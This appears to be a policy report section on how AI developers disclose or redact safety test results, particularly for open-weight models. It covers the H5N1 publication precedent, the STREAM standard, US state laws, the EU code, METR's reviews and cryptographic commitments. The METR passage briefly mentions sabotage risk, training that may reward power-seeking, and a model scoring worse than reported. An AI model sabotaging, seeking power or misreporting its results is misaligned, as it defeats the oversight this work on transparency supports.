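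The board met again that month to consider revised versions of both papers, and reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that someone could misuse Fouchier's data directly and soon, and doubted that health officials could make quick use of it. The board still wanted some further information kept out of Fouchier's paper.

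Michael Osterholm, one of the six, claimed in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about the reversal. CIDRAP, the research centre he directed, reported the letter. Both papers came out later in 2012.

The reversal shows how far expert opinion about a hazard can move in a few months. It doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because the board had new information and was judging different manuscripts.

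NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) lists four features that may justify restricting a paper: the research creates a virus that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little further information and no rare skill or equipment. The list works fairly well for AI tests if "a virus" is replaced by "information". A detailed attack plan that experts had approved might have all four features, but the number of people in a trial has none.

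The comparison fails in other ways. The flu papers themselves contained the dangerous information, whereas an open-weight model's dangerous abilities are in the weights, which the developer publishes. The board first wanted the journals to print an alarming conclusion without the method. AI developers more often publish a reassuring conclusion without the evidence for it, so readers have more reason to want the missing evidence.

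An independent board also took part in the flu researchers' decision. It read the full manuscripts, then published its vote and the reasons on both sides. AI developers usually decide for themselves what to withhold about their own products, and often give no reason.

The board also had no established way to show the details only to people who needed them. AI developers can share theirs with confidential reviewers or government bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. A developer can therefore justify keeping a dangerous rubric out of a public report more easily than the board could justify cutting the flu papers, but has less justification for withholding it from everyone.

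## Reporting standards and legal rules on redaction

Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to leave out of a safety report and whether to disclose the omission. STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain and how to handle dangerous details. A California law on redaction is already in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027. The EU has a code that developers can choose to sign.

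### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and non-profits. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, the scores that would be reassuring or alarming, a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the marking scheme, who or what applied it, how far graders agreed |
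| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, the prompts, tools and further training |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored, what time and resources they had, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, any disagreements |

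Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all of them. A test with human graders and a human baseline has to meet 23.

A report earns 1 point for meeting a criterion in full, 0.5 for meeting a stated minimum, and 0 for anything less. For an autograder, the minimum is to state whether the developer checked it against human experts or another autograder. A full point requires a statistic showing how closely they agreed or, if the developer made no check, an explanation of why. OpenAI's report would probably earn half a point for its long-form threat questions, because OpenAI compared its autograder with an expert but published no agreement rate.

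A high score is therefore a sign of openness. A developer could earn full marks by clearly describing a badly designed test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They also think a report needs full marks on every criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

Scorers may use only the model report, not other papers about the same tests. The gpt-oss model card would lose marks for details that appear only in the paper by Wallace and colleagues, such as the fact that the models answered 52 of TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions. Many readers will open only one document, which justifies the rule even if it may seem harsh to a developer that published the details elsewhere.

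One criterion is stricter for open-weight models. Every report should include a prediction of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If the developer plans to release the weights, the prediction should also cover the next 12 to 24 months. Of all the criteria, this one most directly addresses the problem that attackers can keep improving a model that nobody can recall.

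McCaslin and colleagues don't mark a developer down for omitting sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement. The same rule covers both information hazards and proprietary methods. In their invented example of how to mention a test that can't be described, a company discloses that it tested 12 threat scenarios, that information hazards prevent it from giving details, and that the results supported its risk rating. Readers then at least know that the test exists and how much weight it carried.

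### Scoring the Llama 3 study

STREAM's first version covers question sets and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, so it needs some adapting to fit Meta's chemical and biological trial. The table scores Meta's published account on 12 of the main criteria, counting teams where STREAM would count questions.

| Criterion | What Meta published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and threat | Two skill levels, four stages of planning an attack | 1 |
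| Results that would be reassuring or alarming | None named | 0 |
| Sample task and answer | None | 0 |
| Number of teams | Not stated | 0 |
| Format and scoring | Written plans, scored by stage and then combined | 1 |
| Agreement between graders | Not stated | 0 |
| Safeguards switched on | Not stated | 0 |
| Elicitation | Tools and paper library, in outline | 0.5 |
| Summary statistics | None | 0 |
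| Margin of error | None | 0 |
| Conditions for the baseline group | Six hours with the internet | 0.5 |
| Conclusion and its link to the evidence | Low risk, after review with experts | 0.5 |

The total is 3.5 out of 12, and almost all the points come from the description of the method. Another scorer might differ by half a point on some items, but would find it hard to give Meta any points for its results.

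Meta could earn full points on six of the seven items where it scored zero by adding about a paragraph of text, which would raise the score to 9.5. The paragraph would need to state the number of teams, the average scores, the margin of error, the agreement between graders, whether the model could refuse, and how large an uplift would have changed Meta's conclusion. Because Meta used a Delphi process, the most useful agreement figure would come from the first round, before the graders saw each other's scores. The seventh item is a sample task, which Meta could publish with the dangerous parts blacked out.

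McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies. In their preliminary guidance, they recommend that researchers also report how they recruited participants, how much experience participants had with AI, and what they did to stop the control group from using AI tools. They want reports to be clear about what a small trial can and can't show. Some interviewees doubted that planning an attack on paper is a realistic test. That criticism applies to Meta's design, and more disclosure would not answer it.

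McCaslin and colleagues tested whether different people would score a report the same way by having five people apply a draft of the standard to two recent reports. They then clarified the wording. Reed and colleagues later compared reports with the standard and found gaps in every one, but all the reports were about closed models. Companies with closed models don't yet have a norm of publishing everything, but critics of a company that publishes little about an open-weight model can point to a specific list of what is missing.

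### Three state laws and a European code

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the text, contains a redaction rule that New York and Illinois have since adopted almost word for word. Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers disclose more to the regulator and less to the public than under the state laws.

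| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results that developers must publish | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, in machine-readable form | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Grounds for leaving material out | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
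| Must developers mark and justify redactions? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, likewise | Yes, likewise | No |
| Who sees the full version | Nobody automatically, but the developer keeps it for five years | The same | An outside auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office |
| Open-weight models | Covered above 10²⁶ training operations | The same | The same | Covered above 10²⁵ training operations |
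| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts in 2027, with audits from 2028 | In use since August 2025, voluntary |

Under California's SB 53, only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue, has to publish summaries of its risk assessments. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model need only publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says all frontier developers must summarise their risk assessments, but the statute requires this only of the large ones.

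A developer that redacts a document must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it. This would end undisclosed omissions in any document the rule covers. But the law doesn't provide for anyone to check the reason against the unredacted version. The requirement to keep that version for five years mainly helps if an investigation or lawsuit begins later.

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the final one, having already agreed changes with the legislature. The December version would have given the state's homeland security division and attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols and required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that brought the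 act into line with California's, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that the final version does not require a third-party audit.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also no longer gives state offices the right to see unredacted protocols. But it creates an office that can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York could restore some of what it dropped without passing a new law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

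The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) identify it as the first to require independent audits. Some duties begin in January 2027, but those on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor receive unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes to comply with the act. The developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking, but it can't have a financial interest in the auditor or make payment depend on the findings. The auditor checks compliance with the section that contains the redaction rule, so the audit should cover whether each redaction was necessary. The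 developer then publishes a redacted version of the audit report. State offices are entitled only to this version, so the auditor may see more than the government does.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must write a report on each model that poses what the EU calls systemic risk. They send the report to the EU's AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires some. The public gets at most a summary. The AI Act, which the code helps developers comply with, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. The Act's duties for new models began in August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must comply with the Act but not with the code's specific commitments on reports and summaries.

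Federal law could still displace the three state laws. A House proposal from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and let the federal government stop unsafe releases (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither seems to have passed. In late October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described all three state laws as enacted. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though the new Congress might agree on a federal standard.

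### Where the laws stop short

All three state laws apply to open-weight models. They define "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification, and they make no exception for models that anyone can download. In practice, the size threshold matters more than whether a model's weights are open.

An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. For the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b, this gives an upper limit of roughly

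2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a tenth of the American threshold and probably below the European one. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3 405B, above the European threshold but below the American one. Even if the state laws had been in force when these models came out, neither developer would have had to publish a summary of its tests or justify leaving anything out. California's legislature wrote into its law that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and it told a state agency to review the definitions every year.

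A more basic weakness is that the laws require only summaries. A developer could write that its trial found no significant uplift, leave out every number, and have nothing to mark as redacted. The redaction rule covers deletions from a document, but most of the gaps in open-weight reports concern material that was never included. The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a true sentence about a small trial would probably be allowed.

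The permitted grounds for redaction only partly match the reasons that developers give. Developers can redact dangerous information on grounds of public safety or national security, and can often redact confidential information as trade secrets. Keeping a test usable is not a permitted ground, so a developer that wanted to redact test questions to avoid contamination would have to call them trade secrets or dangerous. Developers must give a reason for each redaction unless the reason itself is too sensitive to state.

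The state laws treat marginal risk more strictly than some developers do. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't discount an answer merely because another open-weight model would give the same one. Under these laws, Thinking Machines' comparison of Inkling with other open-weight models would not be enough to show that the risk was too small to count.

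### Reviewers who judge the redactions

A reviewer who has read a blacked-out passage can tell whether it is dangerous, embarrassing or dull, which other readers can't judge. METR has done this kind of review for Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed. In October 2025, METR (2025) announced a pilot review for which Anthropic had supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe.

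METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions, each marked with a footnote. METR asked four questions about them:

- What is the general nature and scope of the redactions?
- Are the stated reasons right?
- Do they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's?
- Do they affect any point on which METR disagrees with the report?

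Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted these reasons with small corrections. It thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public-safety redaction, and could have published part of one passage with little downside. It concluded that none of the five passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

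Information that Anthropic never put in the report mattered more. METR asked more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers changed its assessment. METR had thought Anthropic gave too little information about whether its training rewarded power-seeking, and considered this a significant problem, but downgraded it to a minor one after seeing unpublished details. METR also learned that Anthropic's automated check of the training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse on it than reported.

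The public knows these facts because METR published them, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them in the report. Reviewers who checked only marked redactions would have approved all five passages and missed the rest.

METR published another such review in May 2026, on Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research, and lists two more from October and November 2026 on Anthropic's August risk report. These reviews all concern closed models and cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research. The method would work equally well for a biology test of an open-weight model, though the reviewers would need expertise in biology. The review could affect the release only if it happened before the weights came out.

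A developer or tester can at least list what it has removed. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato commented on METR's behalf that the redactions covered details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato added that they had not affected METR's conclusions. METR could have included a similar list, only a few lines long, in its account of gpt-oss without revealing anything OpenAI could reasonably object to.

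### Thresholds lodged in advance and tests held by others

Like METR, STREAM (McCaslin et al.) suggests that developers share their thresholds before testing. In its invented example, a company sends its criteria to UK AISI and CAISI on a stated date. The company would raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions held, one of which is that novices score at least 30 percentage points higher with the model. Anyone who knows that rule can work out how close the model came to the higher rating.

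OpenAI registered its thresholds for gpt-oss only internally. Researchers running an uplift study could already use the public registries for trials in medicine and economics, and could file a sensitive threshold privately with a government institute. For open-weight releases, registering thresholds with an outside body still seems to be mostly a proposal.

Third parties already hold and use their own tests. SecureBio wrote its own virology questions and ran them on gpt-oss, and CAISI has private sets of cyber and biological requests. A developer that never sees the questions can't train a model on them or drop the ones that make it look dangerous. The holder can also give the same test to rival models, which makes marginal-risk claims easier to check. The public still has to trust that the test is fair, but when a government institute or non-profit holds it, someone other than the developer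 releasing the model can vouch for it.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment would let a developer fix a hidden document in place without showing it to anyone. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single character of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The developer would:

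1. write the document, such as a threshold or a full table of results
2. add a long random number, and keep both secret
3. publish the hash of the two together, with a date
4. later show the document and the random number to a reviewer, or to everyone

The reviewer repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published string, the document has not changed since that date.

The random number matters because a short secret is easy to guess. If a developer published the hash of a whole-number threshold between 0% and 100% alone, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

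A developer could also commit to every question, answer and mark in a test separately, then reveal only a few that outsiders choose at random. Suppose a test has 200 answers and the developer has wrongly marked 20 of them. If outsiders inspect 20 answers at random, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong mark, and the other 180 questions stay secret. For a dangerous test, vetted reviewers could inspect the answers instead.

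Commitments can't show that a test was good or that the committed numbers were true. A dishonest developer could commit to several thresholds and later reveal whichever one suited it, so someone has to keep count of the commitments. Commitments would work well with the American retention rules. If a developer published the hash of an unredacted report on the day it released the redacted one, a court or regulator could check years later that the copy in the developer's files was the original.

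The technique is old and costs almost nothing, but its use in safety reports on open-weight models seems to be only a proposal so far. OpenAI could have used it to keep its gpt-oss thresholds secret and still let METR confirm, at any later date, that they predated the results.
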